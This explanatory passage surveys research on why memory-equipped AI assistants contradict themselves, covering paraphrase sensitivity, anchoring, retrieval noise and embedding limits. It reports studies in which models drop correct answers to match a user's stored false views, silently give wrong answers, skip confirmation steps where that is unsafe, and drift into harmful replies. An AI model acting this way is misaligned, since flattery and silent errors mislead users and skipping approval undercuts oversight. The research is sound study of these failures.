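GPT-4.1 mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers removed those that shared too many words with the original, then checked the rest with a language model judge and an entailment model. The entailment check required the original and the paraphrase to imply each other. The tested models used deterministic decoding, which always selects the most likely token, so differences between their answers should come mostly from the wording, apart from the server effects described above.

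Rewording usually moved a model's accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. The answers to individual questions changed much more. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the different wordings. In up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, the model's answers received at least two different labels. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, had these results:

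| Benchmark | Accuracy with original wording | Change when the most common result counts | Questions whose result changed | Sets with at least two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | +0.1 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | −1.2 points | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | −0.4 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | −3.5 points | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Accuracy can stay the same when individual results change, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. The smaller Qwen 3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on TruthfulQA by both counts, although the result changed for 23% of the questions.

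Answers on the factual benchmarks were labelled correct, incorrect or not attempted. A change of label is not always a contradiction, because the model may answer once and not attempt the question the next time. The labels also miss some contradictions, because two incompatible wrong answers both count as incorrect. This may hide some conflicts on a subset of SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1 answered half of the questions incorrectly.

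Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more stable, but neither size nor reasoning removed the problem. A model that got a question wrong could sometimes answer it correctly when it was worded differently. Counting a question as known if any wording produced the right answer raised a model's accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points.

### Newer models

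The newest model in that study is GPT-4.1, from 2025. Evidence on models from 2026 is more scattered, and no experiment repeats the study's design with them. The closest is *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which rewrote logic questions into equivalent forms, such as by changing "if A then B" to "if not B then not A". At temperature 0, GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% overall and GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3%. A model got credit only if it answered both versions correctly, so GPT-5.4's remaining 13.4% may include questions it answered consistently but incorrectly.

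*Hallucination-R1* (2026) used a model trained to write paraphrases that cause errors. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on any one paraphrase, but they still failed noticeably often on the worst of five. Repetition should produce this pattern. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong answer, at least one of five will do so 23% of the time. A user who returns to a subject over many sessions gives the model many chances to make an error.

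*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports less sensitivity to wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 decision problems, and 262 of the rewrites passed checks by two judges. Four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they made a particular type of choice. But this is an average rate, and like accuracy, it can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

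Some agent benchmarks also miss changes in which tasks an agent solves when its overall accuracy stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness to rewording as an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks both times scores 1, even if it solves a different 80. The paper's measure of consistency across repeated runs avoids this problem. For an agent that succeeds at a task with probability p, it is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 minus twice the chance that two runs disagree, so an agent with p = 0.8 scores 0.36. Across 15 models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

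### Whether the scoring or the paraphrases are to blame

A model may give the same answer in a different form, and a program that scores by fixed rules may then mark it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity reported in earlier work. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. When such a program scored the answers to one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Very large formatting effects like those Sclar's group found may therefore be partly due to the scoring.

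Their human check, however, supports a more limited conclusion. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, while correctness on the other 27% depended on the version. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that models are robust. That seems right for overall accuracy, but the other 27% affects a user who asks the same question twice. The researchers also varied only the instructions and the answer format, not the question itself.

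A paraphrase can also change the meaning of a question, in which case a different answer may be reasonable. For example, *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's ideas are, asked models to describe a creature on another planet in several wordings, with ten responses for each. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across the wordings. The wordings differed only slightly, but they didn't ask for exactly the same thing. One asked for an "organism" instead of a "creature", another stated that the creature had evolved on the planet, and a third also asked how it lives.

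The main studies checked that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. In Elazar and colleagues' study, annotators accepted 95.5% of the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues had people compare about 1,250 pairs of questions, and the human judgements matched the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The human check matters because language model judges are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the judges' instructions often changed their verdicts.

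Even a small share of bad paraphrases can distort some of these figures. On GSM8K, human agreement was 92.4%, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If the other 7.6% changed the meaning, independently of one another, almost half of the sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase. The 47% figure is vulnerable to this because a single differing answer is enough for a set to count. The 23% figure is less affected, since one bad paraphrase rarely changes the most common result.

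When GSM8K paraphrases also had to pass a stricter check by GPT-5, the share of questions whose result changed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Paraphrases that changed a question's meaning therefore explain little of the instability in the weaker models, but perhaps a third to a half of it in the two stronger ones. Future tests of frontier models will need better paraphrases than the earlier studies did.

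### Neutral context and the credibility of an answer

A tester can avoid the problem of paraphrasing by keeping the question the same and changing the text around it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a sentence on a related subject before each question. Before a calculation about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, they added the irrelevant statement that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They collected 30 answers without such sentences and 30 with them, and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted. Their cross-contextual consistency score is 1 minus this shift, on a scale from 0 to 1.

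In the tests, stable answers were more likely to be correct. On arithmetic word problems, a correct answer had a 0.92 chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one under the new score (guessing would give 0.5). Agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt gave 0.86, and agreement between paraphrases gave 0.84. On SimpleQA, the figures were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77, in the same order. But on high-school statistics questions, the new score reached only 0.60, which is too low to be of much practical use.

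Raj, Rosati and Majumdar found no such link in 2022, but they tested questions about common misconceptions, which a model can get wrong very consistently. The new result doesn't rule out such errors, but it suggests that an answer deserves less trust if it changes when irrelevant text appears nearby. In a comparison of 26 models, newer models were also more stable on the statistics questions.

### Training and prompting for consistency

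Asking a model to be consistent seems to do little. Bartsch and colleagues tried telling the model to give matching answers, to give the most likely answer, or to choose randomly among the valid ones. The share of consistent answers hardly changed.

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, got much larger gains with a different procedure. The model answers several paraphrases of a question and shortens each answer to one or two words. It then receives a list of all the short answers, together with the original answer, and chooses one for each paraphrase. On TruthfulQA, this raised GPT-4's consistency score from 48 to 90 out of 100.

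Some of the gain is to be expected, because a model that always chooses from the same short list can give only a few different answers. The list also contained the original answer, which the method assumes to be correct. In a real conversation, nobody supplies that answer. The assistant could retrieve its earlier answer from the memory store, but then its consistency would depend on the memory working.

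Training can make the model itself somewhat more consistent. Elazar and colleagues had earlier improved BERT's consistency by penalising it for inconsistent predictions. Raj and colleagues used GPT-4's answers from their procedure to train the much smaller Llama 3 8B, which raised its consistency score from 0.22 to 0.53. Ordinary training on the same benchmark, without the procedure, raised it to 0.50. The trained models also did worse on GSM8K's mathematical problems, and their consistency remained very low on questions that call for long answers.

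Faghih and colleagues tested a simpler technique, in which the model writes its own paraphrases of the question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers with this technique, but some also guessed much more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. This could be a bad tradeoff for an assistant that talks to the same user over many sessions, because it may later contradict any wrong answer it gives.

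### A new context for every answer

An agent with persistent memory is constantly exposed to this variation because the software assembles a new context for every answer. In session 30, the instructions may contain a new date, the recent conversation is different, and the memory store contains other entries. Even if the user asks exactly the same question about supplier B as in session 3, the model receives a different prompt. Rewording the question can also change which memories the software retrieves, and these can affect the answer more than a neutral sentence about tourists because they are often relevant to it.

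The formulas show why a lower temperature helps such an agent so little. Suppose the agent must answer "avoid" or "use" for supplier B, and the probability of "avoid" is 0.8 in half of its contexts and 0.4 in the other half. Across many sessions the average is 0.6, so two randomly chosen sessions disagree with probability 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. At temperature 0, the first half of the contexts always produce "avoid" and the second half always produce "use", so the probability of disagreement is 0.50. The user therefore sees about as many contradictions as before, even though sampling is no longer random.

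## How remembered and accumulated text shifts answers

An agent can reverse its opinion even if its memory works perfectly. Suppose it advised against supplier B in session 3, and in session 30 the software retrieves both that advice and the reasons for it. The software also retrieves entries added after session 3, such as the user's tastes or remarks from other projects. These entries may change the answer even if they are all accurate.

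A single stored fact can pull the answer towards it even when it is irrelevant to the question, an effect called anchoring. A long history can also outweigh the model's initial instructions and opinions.

### Anchoring by an irrelevant memory

TechCrunch's *How memory tools can make AI models worse* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. The researchers recorded that a user's favourite book was *Station Eleven*, then asked models to name a best-selling dystopian book. The models became far more likely to name *Station Eleven*, and more so when the fact came through the memory systems Mem0 and Zep. The article gives no figures for the size of the effect.

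*Station Eleven* is a defensible answer to that question. The memory changed which of several acceptable answers the model picked, and anchoring should be strongest when several answers are acceptable, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an irrelevant memory halves the odds of an answer, meaning its probability divided by the probability of all other answers. If the model gives the budget correctly with probability 0.99, the odds fall from 99 to 49.5 and the probability only to 0.98. If it advises against supplier B with probability 0.6, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and the probability to 0.43, so it no longer gives that advice most of the time.

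On tasks with a definite goal, irrelevant memories may do little harm. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that completed 30.7% of its tasks without memory. Giving it a useful note from a different kind of task on the same website raised its success rate by 1.3 percentage points, while a note that conflicted with the task lowered it by 9.1 points. This result comes from a control experiment on a single model, but it suggests that an unrelated memory is less harmful than one that seems to apply.

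### Relevant memories that mislead

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied memory entries that are correct and on the same subject as the new task but can still mislead the model. In one example, the model must make 24 from 4, 1, 1 and 1. Without memory, Gemini 3 Flash finds the factorial solution, 4! × 1 × 1 × 1. When its memory contains earlier puzzles that it solved with ordinary arithmetic, it keeps trying ordinary arithmetic and fails.

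The benchmark has 1,050 cases in four scenarios. GPT-5.4 turned hand-written outlines into conversations of 18 to 40 turns, which establish a habit or belief, continue with unrelated turns and end with a question that the model can answer without the history. A language model judge scored each answer for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The table gives the average scores without memory and with the full history in the context:

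| Scenario | Gemini 3 Flash, without / with history | Qwen3 30B, without / with history |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from an earlier task no longer apply | 87.1 / 47.0 | 85.8 / 77.0 |
| A method that worked before no longer works | 71.0 / 44.4 | 63.2 / 50.9 |
| A user harshly criticised advice that is now correct | 86.7 / 69.4 | 87.2 / 90.3 |
| The history contains a false premise about safety | 95.9 / 81.9 | 91.2 / 65.8 |

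The averages fell from 85.2 to 60.7 for Gemini and from 81.8 to 71.0 for Qwen. Four memory systems that shorten or select from the history also averaged at least 10 points below the model without memory. Wang and colleagues designed the questions as a stress test in which memory would mislead, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The fourth scenario also relies on false memories, so only the first three show harm from correct memories.

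The controls are good evidence that the content of the history caused the drop. In the third scenario, a user abuses the assistant for recommending epinephrine, a standard emergency treatment for severe allergic reactions, for a child with a rare condition that makes it dangerous. The final question concerns a different, healthy child. Gemini's correctness was 91.1% when the history contained the same medical facts without the abuse, and 66.4% when the abuse was included. On a subset of the first scenario, Gemini scored 92.3 without memory, 94.4 with a harmless history and 31.1 with the misleading one.

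Just a quarter of the misleading history lowered the score on that subset to 36.0, which accounted for most of the total drop. The share of wrong answers is less certain because the two judge models gave different results. Correctness fell from 96.9% to 45.3% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and from 99.9% to 69.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that warns the model about such traps. On a sample of 200 cases, it raised Gemini's scores by 11 to 15 points in three memory setups, but Qwen's by only about 3 to 4. Testing such a fix also requires cases where memory should help, because an agent that ignored its memory would avoid every trap. PersistBench, another benchmark that *Memadapter* (2026) describes, reserves 100 of its 500 cases for that purpose.

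Agents can apply even a sensible permission too broadly. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), users told agents to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, and because of their own notes, the agents kept skipping it in later sessions where that was unsafe. If the project assistant asked for approval in session 3 but claims in session 30 that it needs none, it may be correctly remembering a permission that doesn't cover the current task.

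### Stored misconceptions

A memory can record accurately that a user believes something false. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), the first of the Writer papers, tested whether such a record changes later answers. The researchers took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas, invented a plausible mistaken view for each, and simulated a conversation in which a user defended it. In the standard version, the assistant politely corrected the user. They then gave the conversation to a memory system and put the original question to a model, along with the retrieved memories.

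They call their main measure sycophancy, a term that usually means favouring agreement with the user over accuracy:

sycophancy = (right answers that switch to the user's wrong option) / (questions answered correctly without any history)

The models ran at temperature 0, and the researchers averaged three runs. On the moral dilemmas, the rates were:

| Model | Full conversation in context | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
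|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

On the science and medical questions, the rates under the memory systems ranged from 2.8% to 14.4%. This fits the odds example, since an answer is harder to change when the model assigns it a high probability.

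In this experiment, a switch also contradicts the correction the assistant gave in the earlier conversation. The memory systems often kept the user's claim but left out the assistant's reply. Mem0's rate on the dilemmas was almost the same whether the earlier assistant had agreed with the user (43.7%) or firmly disagreed (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. For GPT-5.2, giving the extractor the assistant's turns as well as the user's cut the rate from 41.0% to 20.3%, and replacing the extracted facts with a prose summary cut it to 12.8%.

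Zep, which sells one of the three systems and so has an interest in the findings, objects that the test prompt told models to answer "solely" from the retrieved memories. Another result in the paper partly supports this objection. When models had the full conversation, the rate was 21.4% with the memory prompt and 12.6% with a minimal prompt. But extracted memories produced a rate of 27.7% even with the minimal prompt. Both the instruction and the missing half of the conversation therefore seem to affect the rate.

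Memory moves a model's answer towards the stored view, whether that view is right or wrong. When the stored view was correct, models that had first answered a dilemma wrongly switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of cases.

In the second Writer paper, *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) moved the test to finance. They gave models information about a user's preferences that contradicted the reference answer, and most models failed. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) describes the design. Eight frontier models answered questions about company filings or carried out longer financial research with tools. The misleading text was a realistic analyst profile or workspace note, which the researchers put directly in the prompt or returned as a tool result.

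Direct insertion lowered accuracy more than the tool call did, but models were somewhat more likely to mention the conflict. With the tool call, which is closer to how a memory system works, most models in the research task gave more than 90% of their wrong answers without mentioning the conflict. A separate company article, Writer's *Personalized AI might be taking your side over the truth* (2026), mentions accuracy drops "as high as 71%" but doesn't identify the model. For self-contradiction, the failure to mention the conflict matters at least as much as the drop in accuracy, because an agent that mentioned it might be openly revising its view.

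### How much text it takes to move an opinion

Long texts can change a model's stated opinions even if nobody has stored a view for it to adopt. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two positions, gave them something to read or discuss, and asked again. For the reading test, the models answered 51 political survey questions before and after reading works by or about political and historical figures. The researchers cut these works off at 80,000 words.

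| Model | Changed answers after reading | Changed answers after doing its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

These models date from 2025, and the percentages count changes in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4's answers had a net shift of only 4.5 points towards the politics of the text. If 18.4% of its answers changed, about 11.5% must have moved with the text and 7% against it. Persuasion by the text therefore doesn't explain a good part of the instability, and some of the changes may have come from ordinary sampling.

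The models' answers shifted more as the conservative texts grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, a shift usually appeared early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move. Geng and colleagues then masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question, but the shifts didn't consistently shrink. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than particular statements, though this test covered only two models, six texts and ten questions.

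Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model that was trying to persuade it. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. Much of this change is a response to active argument, so it is weak evidence of how stored text affects answers without such argument. The study also measured the change immediately after the debate, so it does not show whether the change would last into another session.

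### Persona drift and the attention-decay hypothesis

Developers train a model to answer as a helpful assistant and often add instructions about its role. Persona drift is a gradual move away from that character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure it inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes, while the models played up to 275 characters such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant. They also recorded activations while the models answered normally. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

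assistant axis a = (average activation as the assistant) − (average activation in other roles)

The projection of an activation h onto the axis a, (h · a) / |a|, measures how close the model is to its usual character. Pushing activations away from the assistant end of the axis made models more likely to take on other identities, so the axis affects behaviour as well as describing it.

The models stayed in character during coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks. They drifted when users made emotional disclosures or asked them to reflect on their own nature, sometimes far enough to give harmful replies. Keeping the models' activations within a normal range reduced the harmful replies without making the models less capable.

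This kind of drift probably causes few of the project assistant's contradictions, because planning a launch resembles the bounded tasks. The activations also disappear when the session ends, so the drift could return only if the assistant stored text from the unusual conversation or the software sent that conversation to the model again.

One proposed explanation for persona drift is attention decay. When a model computes the next token, it takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. The weights, called attention, add up to 1. If token j has a relevance score sⱼ, the instructions together receive:

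share = Σ exp(sⱼ) over the instructions / Σ exp(sⱼ) over the whole context

Suppose the instructions are 500 tokens long and each of those tokens gets ten times the attention weight of an ordinary token. In a context of 2,000 tokens, the instructions get 5,000 / (5,000 + 1,500), or 77%, of the total weight. In a context of 20,000 tokens, they get 5,000 / (5,000 + 19,500), or 20%. Real models compute many sets of attention weights and can learn to give instructions more weight, so the drop may be less steep.

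Fading attention to instructions could explain the fast drift in some long conversations. Li and colleagues proposed this attention decay in 2024 after finding significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked with a copy of itself, as cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). But Ko and Geiping's own experiment suggests another cause. Over 20-turn discussions, copies of the same model moved towards a style typical of that model, even when the instructions gave them no side to defend. Discussions that started from the same opening ended differently depending on the model.

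Attention decay also can't explain why drift depends so much on the conversation's subject. If length alone caused drift, a long coding conversation would cause as much as an equally long conversation about the model's nature. The harmless histories in *MemTrapBench* also suggest that length alone isn't the cause. A weaker version of the hypothesis is more plausible, in which the rest of the context influences answers more as the instructions receive a smaller share of attention.

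### Long histories and cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of length and content more directly, using repeated games. The researchers had copies of seven open models play four games in which each player can gain at the others' expense, but all do better if everyone cooperates. The models received an accurate record of everyone's decisions in the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. A game could run for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting three times.

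Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS 20B cooperated in 92.1% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80. Gemma 3 12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% to 9.5% in a trust game. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every length. Several models hardly cooperated with no history, so a short history increased cooperation before longer ones reduced it.

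Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation to a long history keeping uncooperative moves and the retaliation they provoke visible to the players for many rounds. To test this, the researchers replaced the real history with an equally long one of invented cooperative moves. Cooperation largely recovered, so length alone did not cause the decline. Asking the models to answer without written reasoning also often reduced the decline.

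A player that stops cooperating after being exploited hasn't contradicted itself and may be acting sensibly. Its behavior is still indirectly relevant to self-contradiction, because the same model, with the same instructions and a perfectly accurate memory, follows a different policy when given a longer history. An assistant that retrieves three past complaints about supplier B may likewise take a harder line than one that retrieves only the latest.

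### Memory can also hold an agent to its past

Remembered text often makes an agent more consistent. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task resembles a remembered one, agents tend to produce a similar output. The paper calls this experience-following. If the software retrieves the earlier advice against supplier B, the model will probably repeat it, even if it would have given a different answer with an empty context.

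This stability extends to errors, since the agent may copy a wrong answer from memory as readily as a right one. *MemTrapBench* shows the same tendency in arithmetic puzzles where a method that once worked no longer does. A designer who wants fewer contradictions can store the assistant's conclusions, but should also store the reasons for them, so that the model has some basis for detecting when a conclusion no longer applies.

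Experience-following and anchoring may well be the same process. In both, the model's answers shift towards the text in its context. Whether the user sees consistency or a contradiction depends on which text the software retrieves.

### Remembered text and pressure from the user

Models also reverse themselves when a user objects, even with no memory store, so sycophancy rather than memory may explain any reversal that happens during an argument. In the finance experiments, Zhao and colleagues found only low to modest drops in performance when the user rejected an answer or proposed another one, but most models failed when given contradictory preference information. A model can therefore resist open disagreement and still follow a background note.

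The causes can overlap, because a memory of what the user wants may make the model more likely to agree before the user has said anything. Columbia Journalism Review describes research at MIT and Penn State on how 38 people interacted with several models. With memory, the chatbots were more likely to validate users who were wrong, and they mirrored users' political values. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests a case close to the supplier example. It gives the assistant a remembered preference for one candidate and decisive evidence for another, and counts an error if the assistant recommends the preferred candidate, but not if it only mentions that candidate's advantages.

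A tester can separate memory from pressure by asking about supplier B in four conditions, using a fresh copy of the agent each time. Suppose these are the shares of tests in which it reverses its advice:

| | Neutral question | User insists on supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the later memories | 5% | 15% |
| With the later memories | 25% | 60% |

The memories alone add 20 points and the insistence alone adds 10. Together they add 55, 25 more than the sum, so in this invented case the memories also make the model more likely to reverse its answer when the user insists. If a tester ran only the bottom right condition, all of the reversals might look like a reaction to the user.

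### How the advice on supplier B can flip

In session 3, the assistant advises against supplier B because of late deliveries. Given only the late deliveries, it would give this advice with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. By session 30, the memory store contains three more notes, all true and none about deliveries: the user enjoyed a tour of supplier B's factory, admires the design of its catalogue, and once complained that the assistant was too cautious about a venue.

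Suppose each of three notes halves the odds that the assistant advises against supplier B. The odds fall from 4 to 0.5, and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.33. At temperature 0, the assistant would have said "avoid" every time in session 3 and now says "use" every time. The answer changes even though the delivery record is still in the store and in the context, the user's question is neutral, and there is no random sampling.

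If the software also retrieves the assistant's earlier advice, experience-following raises the odds that the assistant repeats it. If the odds are multiplied by 4, they rise to 2, the probability returns to 0.67, and at temperature 0 the assistant again says "avoid". A tester could check this explanation by removing the three notes from a copy of the context and asking the same question. If the old advice comes back, the notes caused the reversal.

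## Retrieval noise: when the right memory does not reach the model

In the last example, the assistant changed its advice even though the delivery record was in the context. Often the relevant record isn't there. What the software retrieves depends on how the user words the question, what else is in the store, and whether a search runs. The resulting variation and errors in which memories reach the context are called retrieval noise. *MemFail* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems, separates retrieval noise from reasoning errors.

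### A small change in wording can push an entry out

Suppose the store holds three entries about supplier B and the software retrieves the two that are most similar to the question, so k = 2. The user asks about the supplier in two ways, with these invented similarities:

| Entry | "What did we decide about supplier B?" | "Could supplier B print the banners?" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against supplier B because of late deliveries | 0.71 | 0.66 |
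| User enjoyed the tour of supplier B's factory | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| User admires supplier B's catalogue | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The advice ranks first with the first wording but third with the second, so in the second case the software leaves it out. The model then receives two favourable notes and no objection, and may well recommend the supplier. The similarity of the advice fell by only 0.05, but when k is fixed, a difference that small can decide whether the model receives a note at all. Setting k to 3 would solve the problem here, but in a larger store the same thing would happen between the third and fourth places.

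The second question retrieves the same two notes every time, so a lower temperature doesn't bring the advice back.

An agent that can call a search tool may retry a failed search with different words. *MemMA* (2026) describes a case where this didn't help. The question was when Melanie went to the museum, and the answer, 5 July 2023, was in the history. The first search missed it. The agent then rewrote its query five times, but the new queries only rephrased the question ("Melanie museum trip date"), and the results drifted towards memories of parks, beaches and camping.

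Approximate search in very large vector databases is another source of variation. To save time, these databases use an index to find likely matches instead of comparing the query with every entry. The search can miss the closest entry, and it may miss different entries after the software rebuilds the index. A personal assistant with only a few thousand entries can avoid this by comparing the query with all of them.

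### Interference grows with the store

Interference is the form of retrieval noise in which similar entries crowd out the right one or are mistaken for it. Suppose each of n similar entries has an independent 2% chance of outranking the right entry. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is 18% for 10 competitors and 87% for 100. If k = 1, it is also the chance that the right entry doesn't reach the model. With a larger k, the software loses the entry only if at least k competitors outrank it:

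| Entries retrieved | 10 competitors | 100 competitors | 500 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| k = 2 | 1.6% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| k = 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 54% |

A larger k therefore postpones the problem. The figures assume that competitors are independent, but real ones are not. A question whose wording matches one note about supplier B tends to match the others too, so retrieval misses the right entry almost every time for some questions and almost never for others. As a result, the figures are too high for k = 1 and can be too low for k = 10.

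Only entries on closely related subjects compete with each other, since a note about the user's holiday will rarely outrank one about the budget. Interference should therefore be worst on the subjects the user discusses most, where the user is also most likely to notice a contradiction. AgingBench, covered in a later section, measures such losses in running agents.

The type of search affects which entries interfere. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) varied the size of the store and how its entries were related, while keeping the question, the right memory and the expected decision the same. Embedding search did worse when many entries had related meanings. Keyword search did worse when other entries repeated the same words or gave a different value for the same item, as the two launch budgets do. Switching between the two methods based on signals in the search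 results improved the ranking and the agent's decisions. Some interference arose after retrieval, when the right memory was in the context but didn't guide the decision.

The software can also retrieve a vaguer version of the right memory in its place. In an example from *MemFail*, a user says that Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown, and the model is asked whether she would write one from a distant resort. The software retrieved an entry saying that she writes them "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" instead of "no". Similarly, the software could retrieve a note that the user "has some doubts about supplier B" instead of the actual advice and the reason for it.

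### What an embedding can represent

Retrieval by embeddings also has a mathematical limit. If an embedding has too few dimensions, some combinations of entries can never be the top k, however the user words the question.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a version of this for embeddings of length 1. Let n be the number of entries, d the number of numbers in each embedding, and C(n, k) the number of different sets of k entries. Suppose that for every such set, some query gives all its members a similarity at least 2γ higher than any other entry. Then:

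C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof compares two queries that retrieve different sets. Some entry is only in the first set and another is only in the second, so the two queries must rank these entries in opposite orders, each time with a gap of at least 2γ. This is possible only if the queries are at least 2γ apart. If we pick one query for each set, the balls of radius γ around these queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there can be at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d such balls, and therefore at most that many sets.

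For a store of ordinary size, the bound is easy to meet. With γ = 0.1, 1,000 entries and k = 10, it requires at least 23 numbers per embedding, while the models that Weller and colleagues tested use 1,024 to 4,096. The true requirement is higher than the bound. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test, so that the vectors did not have to represent language, they needed more than 18 numbers per vector to retrieve every pair from 100 documents, while the bound gives 4. They estimate that 1,024 numbers would be enough to retrieve every pair from about 4 million documents.

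Their practical test is more worrying for agent memory. The LIMIT dataset contains short descriptions of what people like. Each query asks who likes a certain thing, and the right answer is always two people. The queries cover nearly all possible pairs from 46 people. When the store held just those 46 people's descriptions, the best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the right descriptions in the top two, and no model found all of them even in the top 20. With 50,000 descriptions, the models struggled to find 20% of the right ones in the top 100.

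These failures must come from how real models turn language into embeddings, not from the limit in the theorem, because 12 numbers per embedding were enough for the small version when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly. Training one model on similar examples hardly helped. Word matching gave almost perfect results, but its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items in the descriptions with synonyms. The same change lowered the score of one embedding model, Qwen3, by 38.9%.

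LIMIT is an extreme test, since few users ask for every possible pair. But each description lists dozens of unrelated likes and is represented by a single embedding, much like a memory note that covers a whole session. If the advice on supplier B is one sentence in a note that also covers the venue, the guest list and the budget, a question about the supplier may match the note poorly.

### How much disagreement comes from retrieval

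An experiment by researchers at the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland separates retrieval noise from prompt sensitivity. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system retrieves documents and gives them to a model along with the question. In the main tests, an embedding model retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answer.

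A larger model wrote five paraphrases of each question. For questions with short answers, it also received the correct answer, because without it some paraphrases changed the meaning, including one that turned a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. On the HotpotQA dataset, accuracy was 37.0% for the original questions, 36.4% for paraphrases written with the answer and 27.4% for those written without it.

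Llama then answered the paraphrases under two conditions. With free retrieval, passages were retrieved separately for each paraphrase. With fixed documents, every paraphrase came with the passages retrieved for the original question. Llama always chose the most likely token, so sampling added almost no variation to the answers. A judge model decided whether each pair of answers agreed.

The share of disagreement that disappears with fixed documents is:

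share removed = (agreement with fixed documents − agreement with free retrieval) / (100% − agreement with free retrieval)

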